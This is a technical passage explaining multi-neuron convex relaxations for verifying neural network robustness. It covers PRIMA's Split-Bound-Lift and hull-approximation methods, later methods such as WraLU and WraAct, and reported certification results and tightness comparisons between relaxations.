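### The Split-Bound-Lift Method on two ReLUs

For each group, PRIMA has to turn constraints on the k inputs into constraints on the k inputs and k outputs together. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with two ReLUs that have pre-activations x₁ and x₂ and post-activations y₁ and y₂. The inputs satisfy

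−2 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1.2.

This region is the diamond from the kPoly example with its top corner cut off.

PRIMA first splits the region along x₁ = 0 and then splits each half along x₂ = 0. Both ReLUs are linear on each of the four resulting pieces.

Next, PRIMA adds one output variable, y₂, and leaves y₁ for later. In the upper left piece, x₂ is positive, so y₂ = x₂. In the lower left piece, x₂ is negative, so y₂ = 0. The corners of the two pieces are now points in three dimensions:

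| Piece | Corners (x₁, x₂, y₂) |
|---|---|
| upper left | (0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (−0.8, 1.2, 1.2), (0, 1.2, 1.2) |
| lower left | (0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) |

PRIMA then takes the convex hull of the two pieces, which has five faces:

- x₁ ≤ 0
- y₂ ≥ 0
- y₂ ≥ x₂
- y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75
- 2y₂ ≤ 2 + x₁ + x₂

The last inequality already relates the second neuron's output to the first neuron's input. At x₁ = −2, x₂ = 0, it forces y₂ to be 0, while the line above it would allow 0.75. The right half is a mirror image, with x₁ ≥ 0 replacing x₁ ≤ 0 and 2y₂ ≤ 2 − x₁ + x₂ replacing the last inequality.

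PRIMA now repeats the procedure for y₁. It sets y₁ = 0 in the left half and y₁ = x₁ in the right half, and takes the convex hull of the two halves in four dimensions. The final constraints are

- x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2
- 0.375x₂ − y₂ ≥ −0.75
- y₁ ≥ 0 and y₁ ≥ x₁
- y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x₂

Only the first of these, the joint constraint, involves both neurons. It becomes the left half's inequality when y₁ = 0 and the right half's when y₁ = x₁.

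The second constraint is the triangle relaxation's upper line for the second ReLU. Its slope is 1.2/3.2 = 0.375 because the ReLU's input lies between −2 and 1.2. The first ReLU's upper line, y₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 1, is not listed because the joint constraint implies it, as in the kPoly example. For the second ReLU, the joint constraint implies only y₂ ≤ 0.5x₂ + 1, which is looser than the triangle's line, so the triangle's line stays in the list.

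How much does the joint constraint gain? Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes y₁ + y₂. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, the two triangles allow y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0.75, so the triangle LP's upper bound is 2.75. The joint constraint gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 2,

which is the true maximum. In this example, every corner of the final set is a combination of inputs and outputs that the two ReLUs actually produce on the region, so the set is their exact convex hull.

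### Why PRIMA adds one output at a time

kPoly adds all outputs at once and computes a single hull in 2k dimensions. PRIMA merges only two pieces at a time, and the first merges have just k + 1 dimensions. For a group of three ReLUs, it computes four hulls in four dimensions, two in five, and one in six.

The time needed to compute an exact hull grows exponentially with the dimension, so the early, lower-dimensional hulls take much less time than the last. Lower-dimensional pieces also tend to have fewer corners and constraints. PRIMA saves more time by approximating the hulls. Its approximation is exact in up to three dimensions and loses precision only gradually after that, so working in few dimensions also gives a tighter result.

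Adding the outputs one by one does not itself make the result looser. In the example, y₁ is always 0 in the left half and always equals x₁ in the right half. Because y₁ is a linear function of x₁ within each half, the verifier gets the same hull whether it adds y₁ before or after merging the pieces. Any looseness in PRIMA's result for a group of ReLUs comes from the octahedral constraints or the approximate hulls.

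In a test on 100 images with the same MNIST network, the stepwise procedure with exact hulls reduced the average time per image from 133 to 107 seconds. Approximating the hulls as well reduced it to 15.5 seconds. Most of the speed-up on ReLUs therefore comes from the approximation, which works well partly because the stepwise procedure keeps the problems small. A group of four ReLUs now takes less than 50 milliseconds, but Müller and colleagues found it more effective to use the saved time on many different groups of three.

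### Sigmoid and tanh

The Split-Bound-Lift Method needs a division of the input range into parts and, for each part, one line below the activation function and one above. The function doesn't have to be linear on each part. For a ReLU, the parts are the negative and the positive numbers, and the two lines coincide in each.

For sigmoid and tanh, PRIMA splits the range at a point c and uses DeepPoly's lines on each part. It chooses c to minimize the area of the single-neuron relaxation.

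When tanh's input range of −1 to 1 is split at 0, DeepPoly's lines between 0 and 1 are y = 0.76x below the curve and y = 0.42x + 0.34 above it. Between −1 and 0, they are y = 0.42x − 0.34 below the curve and y = 0.76x above it.

The convex hull of the two parts is a quadrilateral with corners (−1, −0.76), (0, 0.34), (1, 0.76) and (0, −0.34) and an area of 0.68. DeepPoly's relaxation on the undivided interval is a parallelogram with an area of 1.37, so the split halves the area even before PRIMA adds a second neuron.

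PRIMA handles a group with the same steps as in the ReLU example. It splits the input region at each neuron's c, adds one output, bounds that output with the two lines, merges the pieces and continues with the next output. Unlike in the ReLU example, the output can take any value between the two lines instead of a single value, so each corner of a piece usually becomes two, one on each line.

If PRIMA added three outputs at once, one corner could turn into eight. Working in steps avoids much of this growth because each merge discards points that are no longer corners of the combined set. According to Müller and colleagues, computing the exact hull directly for three sigmoid or tanh neurons can take minutes, whereas PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. Even the exact hull is not the tightest relaxation of the group, because the lines enclose the curves only approximately.

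### Max-pooling

A max-pooling function has several inputs, so PRIMA splits its domain by which input is largest rather than by the sign of one input. This gives one region for each input, and the function is exactly linear on every region because y = xᵢ wherever xᵢ is the largest.

For y = max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the two regions are the halves of the square on either side of the diagonal. Merging them gives

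y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≤ 1 and y ≤ x₁ + x₂.

DeepPoly would store only the constant 1 as the upper bound. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the true output is 0, that bound would allow any y up to 1, but the inequality y ≤ x₁ + x₂ leaves only y = 0.

A function with d inputs has d regions, and a group of k such functions has up to dᵏ combinations of regions, so the number grows quickly with k. For example, two windows of four pixels each have eight inputs in total and give 16 combinations.

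Müller and colleagues say PRIMA can handle max-pooling, but they did not test it on a max-pooling network. ERAN comes with two pretrained max-pooling networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, but ETH Zurich lists no PRIMA results for either.

### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with DeepPoly on eight ordinarily trained MNIST networks. They used 100 images per network and chose radii at which DeepPoly certified fewer than half of the images. PRIMA formed its groups within sets of ten neurons. In the table, "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons, and the convolutional networks have 3,604 neurons.

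| Activation | Network | ε | Correctly classified | DeepPoly certified | PRIMA certified | DeepPoly seconds | PRIMA seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 97 | 38 | 61 | 0.3 | 72.5 |
| tanh | 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 98 | 18 | 52 | 0.4 | 186.0 |
| tanh | 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 98 | 39 | 68 | 0.6 | 170.0 |
| tanh | convolutional | 0.005 | 99 | 16 | 30 | 0.4 | 27.8 |
| sigmoid | 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 99 | 30 | 53 | 0.3 | 96.9 |
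| sigmoid | 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 99 | 38 | 56 | 0.5 | 336.4 |
| sigmoid | 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 99 | 43 | 73 | 1.0 | 267.0 |
| sigmoid | convolutional | 0.014 | 99 | 30 | 51 | 0.5 | 47.0 |

PRIMA certified between 14 and 34 more images per network. It also took roughly 70 to 670 times as long, but under six minutes per image is still practical. The choice of radii favours a large difference, because at very small radii the weaker verifier already certifies nearly every image and the stronger one can add little.

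These numbers do not isolate the effect of the joint constraints, because PRIMA differs from DeepPoly in three other ways. It splits each curve at c, which tightens even the single-neuron relaxation. It solves an LP, while DeepPoly only substitutes bounds. It also refined the intermediate bounds on the six fully connected networks. PRIMA didn't use this refinement on the convolutional networks, so it can't explain the gains of 14 and 21 images there, but the other two differences may still contribute. Comparing PRIMA with an LP that has the same single-neuron constraints but no groups would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't do this for sigmoid or tanh. It also doesn't report how many images an attack failed on, so it is unclear how many of the uncertified images are robust.

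Later work suggests that the relaxation of curved functions could still be improved. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) presents WraAct, which also computes joint inequalities for groups of neurons. WraAct simplifies the activation function to one with two linear pieces and encloses that function, instead of merging the pieces of a divided curve. On sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling, the paper reports that WraAct is on average 400 times faster than PRIMA's method and 150 times more precise. The effect on certification is smaller. The paper reports that WraAct certifies up to 20 more samples than PRIMA on a benchmark of 100.

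### Bounding a steering angle

Müller and colleagues also applied PRIMA to a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The network uses DAVE, an architecture NVIDIA developed for self-driving cars, and contains both ReLU and tanh activations. It has 107,032 neurons and more than 27 million connections, and takes a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels as input. They trained it on a public driving dataset from the online school Udacity, using adversarial training.

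There is no correct class to certify here, because the output is a number. PRIMA instead computes an upper and a lower bound on the angle over all images in the perturbation region. These bounds limit how far the prediction can be from the correct angle. The researchers evaluated every twentieth of 1,974 test images, at perturbations of one and two brightness levels out of 255, and compared PRIMA with GPUPoly:

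| ε | Verifier | Mean certified limit on the error | Mean width of the certified range | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | GPUPoly | 10.35° | 5.75° | 1.55 |
| 1/255 | PRIMA | 10.17° | 5.30° | 154.2 |
| 2/255 | GPUPoly | 18.35° | 19.63° | 2.41 |
| 2/255 | PRIMA | 17.05° | 17.03° | 239.5 |

On unperturbed images, the network's mean error is 7.37°. An attack with projected gradient descent raises it to 9.41° at radius 1/255 and 11.46° at 2/255. The true worst-case error lies between the attack's result and the certified limit, and PRIMA narrows this gap by about 19% at both radii compared with GPUPoly. The improvement is only 0.18° at 1/255 but 1.3° at 2/255. PRIMA takes about a hundred times as long as GPUPoly at both radii, so GPUPoly is probably good enough at the smaller one.

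At the larger radius, the attack's result and PRIMA's limit differ by 5.6°. Part of this gap may come from the relaxation and part from the attack, which is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

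## How PRIMA approximates convex hulls

PRIMA's Split-Bound-Lift Method computes seven convex hulls for every group of three ReLUs, so it must compute each one quickly. Müller and colleagues designed an approximate algorithm for this, the Partial Double Description Method. The set it returns may be larger than the true hull but always contains it, so the resulting constraints are sound.

### Vertices and inequalities

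A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. It is both the set of all weighted averages of its vertices (corners) and the set of all points that satisfy a list of inequalities, so listing either the vertices or the inequalities is enough to describe it.

The convex hull of two polytopes is easy to compute from their vertices, and their intersection is easy to compute from their inequalities, because in each case one only has to pool the two lists. PRIMA needs intersections to split a group's input region and convex hulls to merge the pieces, and the LP solver requires the result as inequalities.

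Converting between the inequality and vertex descriptions is difficult because one can be exponentially longer than the other. A cube in d dimensions has 2d inequalities but 2ᵈ vertices, and these counts are swapped for the region where the absolute values of the d coordinates add up to at most 1. Conversion in either direction is NP-hard in general.

### Duality

Duality turns the hull problem into an intersection problem. The dual of a two-dimensional polytope is the set of all points (a₁, a₂) for which

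a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 1

holds everywhere in the polytope. Each point of the dual therefore stands for an inequality that is valid on the original polytope.

Let P be a tall rectangle, with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and let Q be a wide rectangle with the two ranges exchanged. Each vertex of P gives an inequality that every point (a₁, a₂) in P's dual must satisfy. The vertex (1, 2) gives a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 1, and the other three vertices give the same inequality with different signs. Together they make the dual a diamond with vertices (±1, 0) and (0, ±½). Each vertex of the diamond corresponds to one of P's inequalities. For example, (1, 0) corresponds to x₁ ≤ 1, and (0, ½) corresponds to ½x₂ ≤ 1, or x₂ ≤ 2. So if we have both P's vertices and its inequalities, we can convert to the dual without any calculation, by treating the vertices as inequalities and the inequalities as vertices.

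An inequality is valid on the hull of P and Q exactly when it is valid on both rectangles. The dual of the hull is therefore the intersection of the two duals. Q's dual is a diamond with vertices (±½, 0) and (0, ±1), and the two diamonds intersect in an octagon:

| Vertices of the intersection | Inequalities of the hull |
|---|---|
| (±½, 0) | −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 |
| (0, ±½) | −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2 |
| (±⅓, ±⅓) | ±x₁ ± x₂ ≤ 3 |

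Suppose an algorithm misses the vertices (½, 0) and (−½, 0). The intersection it computes is too small, and the hull loses the limits x₁ ≤ 2 and x₁ ≥ −2. The hull then extends to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), but it still contains both rectangles. In general, each vertex missing from the dual removes an inequality from the hull, and removing an inequality can only enlarge a set. PRIMA can therefore use an incomplete intersection and remain sound.

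The definition above requires the origin to lie inside the polytope, but PRIMA cuts the polytope at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so the origin is not inside any of the pieces. PRIMA therefore adds a coordinate equal to 1 to every point and works with the cone of all non-negative multiples of these points. The dual of this cone represents all valid inequalities, whatever their constant terms.

### The Partial Double Description Method

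The classical double description method, which kPoly uses through the cdd library, keeps a complete list of vertices and a complete list of inequalities. PRIMA's version keeps the list of inequalities complete in the dual but allows vertices to be missing, hence "partial". To merge two polytopes P and Q, it

1. converts both to their duals by exchanging the lists;
2. checks each vertex of P's dual against all the inequalities of Q's dual at once, and keeps those that satisfy every one;
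3. draws a line from each vertex strictly inside Q's dual to each vertex outside it, and records the point where the line first meets the boundary of one of Q's inequalities (this is called ray-shooting);
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 with P and Q exchanged;
5. merges the two lists of points;
6. removes redundant points;
7. converts the result back.

In the example, the vertices (0, ±½) of P's dual lie inside Q's dual, and (±1, 0) lie outside. The line from (0, ½) to (1, 0) first meets the boundary 2a₁ + a₂ = 1 at (⅓, ⅓), and the other three lines give the remaining points (±⅓, ±⅓). The first pass thus finds six of the octagon's eight vertices, all except (±½, 0). The second pass keeps these two because they are vertices of Q's dual that lie inside P's dual. It also finds (±⅓, ±⅓) again, and step 6 removes the duplicates.

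Step 6 drops a point if another point satisfies at least the same inequalities with equality. This never removes a true vertex of the intersection. But some of the remaining points may not be true vertices, and dropping one of them can make the intersection smaller than necessary if the true vertices around it are missing.

In the original space, ray-shooting combines two inequalities of one piece into an inequality that is valid on both. The two-ReLU example from the previous section shows this. The upper left piece satisfies 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0. The first also holds on the lower left piece, but the second fails at its corner (0, −2, 0), where x₂ − y₂ = −2. Adding 0.625 times the first to the second gives

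0.75 + 0.375x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0,

which is exactly 0 at that corner and valid on both pieces. It is the upper line y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75 that PRIMA found there.

The classical method adds the inequalities of one dual to the other dual one by one and computes all vertices exactly after each step. If v vertices divide evenly between the two sides of a new inequality, up to v²/4 lines between them cross its boundary, and each can produce a new vertex. The next step starts from this longer list, so the number of vertices can grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the inequalities at once, so this growth happens only once in each direction. For two duals with 26 vertices each, PRIMA has at most 2 × (26 + 169) = 390 points before step 6.

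### Exactness and running time

Müller and colleagues state that the method is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions. A vertex in three dimensions lies on the boundaries of three inequalities, so at least two of them come from the same dual. If all three do, the point is already a vertex of that dual, and the method keeps it. If two come from P's dual and one from Q's, the point lies where an edge of P's dual crosses a face of Q's, and ray-shooting along that edge should find it. In four dimensions, a vertex can lie on two boundaries from each dual, and ray-shooting in either direction may miss it.

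However, the proof in the April 2021 version of the paper has a gap, because it assumes that one end of the crossed edge lies inside the other dual. Consider a square with vertices (±1, ±1) and a diamond with vertices (±1.5, 0) and (0, ±1.5). They intersect in an octagon, but every vertex of each lies outside the other, so ray-shooting as described has no starting point and finds nothing. The paper's two-ReLU example also requires a line that starts on a boundary instead of strictly inside, so the software presumably does more than the printed algorithm. The gap does not affect soundness. Every recorded point satisfies all the inequalities of both duals, so the computed intersection is never too large.

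Even without the gap, the guarantee would cover few of the hulls PRIMA computes. For a group of three ReLUs, every hull has at least four dimensions, so none is guaranteed to be exact. For a group of two, only the first merges produce three-dimensional hulls.

The worst-case time for one merge is

O(n_v · n_a⁴ + n_a² log n_a²),

where n_v is the number of vertices and n_a the number of inequalities of a piece in the original space. Most of this time goes into removing redundant points. Ray-shooting can produce on the order of n_a² points, which makes about n_a⁴ pairs to compare, and each comparison involves up to n_v dual inequalities. The time is therefore polynomial in the length of the two lists. But the lists themselves grow quickly with the group size. Going from three neurons to four roughly triples the number of octahedral constraints, which raises its fourth power by a factor of about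 90.

Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA's approximation with exact convex hulls on about 400 groups of three ReLUs, all from the verification of a single MNIST image. Combined with the stepwise merging, the approximation was 200 times faster on average, and its polytopes had only a few percent more volume. Both the exact and the approximate joint relaxations had on average a third of the volume of the separate triangles.

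The approximate hulls also had a quarter as many inequalities, which made the LPs faster to solve. When PRIMA also refined the intermediate bounds, using approximate hulls reduced its running time by 70% and let it certify 3% more images. A looser relaxation of one group cannot explain the additional certified images, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a more varied set of constraints that tightened the bounds on individual neurons.

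### WraLU

PRIMA's hull algorithm works for any polytopes and doesn't use the ReLU's shape. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presented WraLU, a faster method that uses this shape. WraLU takes the lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x directly from the definition of the ReLU, and obtains the upper bounds by tilting the inequalities that describe the group's input region.

In the two-ReLU example, the input region has the vertices (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2), (2, 0) and (0, −2), and one of its inequalities is 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. WraLU first looks for the largest number β such that

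2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ βy₁

holds at all five vertices. Only (2, 0) and (0.8, 1.2) have a positive y₁, and they allow β up to 4/2 = 2 and 4/0.8 = 5. So β = 2. WraLU then subtracts a multiple of y₂ in the same way. The two vertices with positive y₂ both allow 2.4/1.2 = 2, which gives

2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ 0.

This is the joint constraint that PRIMA computed with three hulls. For each neuron, WraLU also computes a version that subtracts a multiple of y − x instead of y, and keeps the version with the positive multiple. For the inequality 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 0, this gives 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 1.6(y₂ − x₂), which is again the upper line y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75.

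Checking the vertices is enough because the ReLU is convex. Subtracting a non-negative multiple of y or y − x from a linear expression gives a concave function of the inputs, and a concave function on a polytope takes its smallest value at a vertex. WraLU needs only the vertices of the input region, so it computes them once, in k dimensions instead of 2k. The remaining steps take O(d² · n_a · n_v) time for a polytope in d dimensions. The number of inequalities is also predictable, because each input inequality produces one upper bound and each neuron adds two lower bounds.

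The restriction to non-negative multiples also explains what WraLU misses. Ma and colleagues give the example of a triangular input region with vertices (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (3, −1). Here the exact hull includes the inequality

3y₂ ≤ 2 − x₁ + 2x₂ + y₁

and its mirror image, in which y₁ or y₂ appears on the larger side. WraLU cannot produce them. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2, it allows y₁ = 0 together with y₂ = 2.25, while the exact hull limits y₂ to 2 when y₁ is 0. In fact, WraLU's output for this region is no tighter than two separate triangle relaxations.

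The result can depend on the order in which WraLU adds the outputs. A variant called WraLUX runs WraLU in two opposite orders and keeps both sets of inequalities. Ma and colleagues compared the methods on random input regions with 3ᵏ inequalities plus a range of −5 to 5 for each input, and estimated volumes by random sampling. In the table, a volume of 1 means the approximation is as tight as the exact hull.

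| Method | Volume, 3 ReLUs | Time, 3 ReLUs | Time, 4 ReLUs | Inequalities, 4 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 381 ms | 596 s | 38,035 |
| Separate triangles | 15 | 0.04 ms | 0.03 ms | 12 |
| PRIMA's method | 4.1 | 1.1 ms | 21 ms | 282 |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 0.4 ms | 0.8 ms | 80 |
| WraLUX | 1.5 | 0.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 152 |

WraLU was three times as fast as PRIMA's method for three ReLUs and 27 times as fast for four. It also handled groups of eight within ten seconds. However, the volume comparison put PRIMA at a disadvantage, because its software accepts only octahedral input regions and Ma and colleagues had to enlarge each random region to an octahedral one first. In a real verification run, the regions are already octahedral, and Müller and colleagues found a loss of only a few percent in that setting.

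Results inside a verifier fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues replaced PRIMA's hull method with WraLU and tested 100 correctly classified images on each of ten networks. With groups of four, PRIMA certified 94 images in total that DeepPoly alone could not, and the version with WraLU certified 95. Total running time fell by only 16%, since much of that time is spent solving LPs. The gain in precision was clearer on twelve larger networks with groups of three, where the WraLU version certified 122 additional images and PRIMA certified 97.

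WraLU's speed also makes groups of five practical on small networks. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 110 neurons, PRIMA certified at most 65 of 100 images under any grouping that Ma and colleagues tried. WraLU with groups of five certified 71, taking about 71 seconds per image. But when allowing more overlap raised the number of groups from about 31,000 to 495,000, it certified only 49. More valid constraints should never make an LP weaker, so the likely cause is numerical error. Ma and colleagues warn that with very many constraints, the solver sometimes reports that an LP has no solution, and they count such images as failures. Because of these errors, WraLUX certified no more images than DeepPoly on two large convolutional networks, while PRIMA certified 13 and 2 more than DeepPoly.

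### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* extends WraLU's approach to sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with a method called WraAct. WraAct builds the limits for its simplified two-piece functions much as WraLU does for a ReLU, and it produces about half as many constraints as PRIMA's method on average. On a benchmark of 100 samples, its joint constraints certified more than 40, compared with fewer than 10 for single-neuron constraints. Verifying a residual network with 22,000 neurons took less than a minute per sample.

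*Support Triangle Machine* (Li and Hao, 2025) starts from an existing single-neuron relaxation instead of the activation function. Like PRIMA and WraLU, the method adds one output at a time. For each output, it breaks the single-neuron relaxation into linear parts, extends each part to the whole group with a simple geometric construction, and combines the results. A verifier could therefore turn any typical single-neuron relaxation into a joint one without a new derivation for each activation function. Li and Hao report better precision with no loss of efficiency.

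For some groups, a formula can replace the hull algorithm. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) considers ReLUs whose pre-activation limits depend on a shared variable t between −1 and 1. At t = −1 and t = 1, a ReLU's convex hull is the usual triangle. The paper proves that these two triangles determine the exact hull of one ReLU over the whole range of t, since every point of the hull is a weighted average of one point from each triangle. It uses the same triangles to describe the exact joint hull of two ReLUs.

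## Which relaxation is tighter in principle

Relaxation A is at least as tight as relaxation B if, on every network, B contains every point of A. A verifier using A can then certify every image it could certify using B. Such comparisons need no experiments, but they hold only if both relaxations start from the same intermediate bounds.

### The order for fixed intermediate bounds

DeepPoly keeps two of the triangle's three inequalities for each unstable ReLU. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that back-substitution finds the optimum of an LP with one lower and one upper line per neuron. So DeepPoly solves the triangle LP without some of its constraints, and its bound can't be tighter than the triangle LP's.

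kPoly and OptC2V keep all the triangle constraints and add further valid inequalities, so neither can be looser than the triangle LP.

The triangle LP can give a tighter bound than DeepPoly, and kPoly can give a tighter bound than the triangle LP. In the one-pixel network with two identical neurons, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.7 on the score difference, the triangle LP gives −0.2, and kPoly gives 0.3, which is exact.

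The order may not hold when the intermediate bounds differ, which is probably why the triangle LP certified more images than kPoly on the large convolutional MNIST network. FastC2V has no fixed place in the order because it replaces the triangle's upper line instead of adding to it.

### Why PRIMA is not always tighter than kPoly

For a group of two or three ReLUs, kPoly computes the exact convex hull, while PRIMA computes an approximation that contains it. Given the same group and the same octahedral constraints, PRIMA's relaxation can therefore be as tight as kPoly's but never tighter. PRIMA's advantage is that it processes far more groups and so relates many more pairs of neurons.

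PRIMA's groups may not include all the ones kPoly would use. For a group of five neurons, kPoly computes the hulls of all ten subsets of three. PRIMA usually lets two groups share at most one neuron, so it could include at most two of these ten subsets, for example neurons 1, 2, 3 and neurons 1, 4, 5. Even with exact hulls, PRIMA could therefore miss a constraint that kPoly finds. For ReLU networks, PRIMA is guaranteed to be at least as tight as the triangle LP, but it isn't guaranteed to be at least as tight as kPoly.

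### kPoly and OptC2V are incomparable

The network that Singh and colleagues used to illustrate kPoly doesn't separate it from OptC2V. The task there was to bound y₁ + 2y₂, where y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and both pixels lie between −1 and 1. The triangles give 5, while kPoly gives the exact maximum, 4. OptC2V's inequalities for the two neurons include y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, so

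y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ (1 + x₂) + 2(1 − x₂) = 3 − x₂ ≤ 4.

The two methods give different bounds after a small change to the output. Suppose a skip connection carries the pixel x₁ past the hidden layer, so that the output is y₁ + y₂ − x₁. Its true maximum is 1, and kPoly's joint constraint for the two ReLUs, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, gives exactly that bound.

OptC2V gives 2. Its upper limits are

- y₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,
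- y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

At x₁ = x₂ = 0, OptC2V's constraints allow y₁ = y₂ = 1, so the output can reach 2. The triangle relaxations also give 2, so OptC2V is no tighter here.

This is because OptC2V takes a separate average for each neuron. At the centre, y₁ = 1 is the average of the outputs at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where y₁ is 2 and 0, while y₂ = 1 comes from the other two corners, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No single average of the four corners gives both values at the centre, and kPoly's joint constraint excludes this combination.

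In the opposite case, OptC2V is exact and kPoly isn't. Let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both pixels between 0 and 1, and let the output be y − x₂. Its true maximum is 0, which OptC2V proves because y ≤ x₂ is one of its inequalities. With only one ReLU, kPoly reduces to the triangle relaxation, whose upper bound is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, this allows an output of 0.5.

The same thing happens with x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the network that computes the larger of two inputs. kPoly gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. OptC2V gives the exact bound because it includes the inequality max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which kPoly lacks here.

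| Quantity | Exact | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | kPoly | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum of 0.3 + y₂ − y₁ (one pixel) | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| maximum of y₁ + 2y₂ | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| maximum of y₁ + y₂ − x₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| maximum of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| maximum of x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The skip connections keep the examples short but aren't essential, because an ordinary layer can pass on a pixel value between 0 and 1 through a stable ReLU, and kPoly doesn't include stable neurons in its groups. A verifier could also put both kinds of inequality into the same LP to get a bound at least as tight as either method's.

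### How far the triangle LP falls short

Salman and colleagues measured how much precision even the best triangle LP loses compared with exact verification. They solved LPs for all the intermediate bounds as well as for the final property. The LPs within a layer are independent, so the team could solve them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

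The first experiment estimated the robust error of several MNIST networks. A network's robust error is the share of test images that it misclassifies for at least one input in the perturbation region. Successful attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certified images give an upper bound. The experiment compared the triangle LP with an exact MILP verifier and with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which amounts to back-substitution with fixed slopes. The MILP solver often reached its time limit of 3,600 seconds and then gave a range instead of a single value. The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs.

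| Training | ε | Robust error according to MILP | Upper limit from triangle LP | Upper limit from fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to be certifiable | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| to be certifiable | 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

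In the first row, the MILP verifier proved that the robust error is at most 13.5%, while the triangle LP could only prove a bound of 26.4%. So for at least 12.9% of the test images, the network is robust but the LP failed to prove it. For the network trained on adversarial examples, this share was at least 27.2%.

Salman and colleagues concluded that solving the LP exactly does not improve much on the fast method. This slightly understates the improvement in the first row, where the LP closed about 40% of the gap between the fast method and the MILP verifier's upper limit. But no verifier subject to the single-neuron barrier can close the remaining 60% or so.

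The second experiment used binary search to find the largest radius that each method could certify, and compared it with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. It covered only ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the LPs took so long. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For MNIST networks trained to be certifiable, it was less than 1.5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks.

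Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, since the true limit lies between the two radii. But in the first experiment, wherever the exact robust error was known, the attack underestimated it by only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, so the relaxation probably causes most of the gap.

The last two rows of the table also show that the loss depends on the network. Salman and colleagues note that people can still build certifiable networks with a loose relaxation, because training can favour networks on which the relaxation is tight. Interval arithmetic is much looser than the triangle LP, yet training with it had given the best certified accuracy at the time.

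### What single-neuron relaxations can bound exactly

Training can only find such a network if one exists for the function it has to learn. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies when one exists for continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. For each relaxation, it examines whether some finite ReLU network computes a given function and gets exact bounds from the relaxation on every box of inputs.

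For functions of one input, tighter relaxations can handle more functions:

- Interval arithmetic can handle every monotone function, but not every convex one. The absolute value |x| is a counterexample.
- DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can handle every monotone and every convex function. Baader and colleagues left open whether they can handle all the others.
- A multi-neuron relaxation can handle every function, using a network with one hidden layer, if it relaxes all the ReLUs in that layer jointly.

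Tightness also depends on the network. For x between −1 and 1, |x| ranges from 0 to 1. A network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Interval arithmetic bounds each term by 1 and the sum by 2. DeepPoly bounds the terms from above by 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, which sum to 1, the exact maximum. It also gets the exact minimum, 0.

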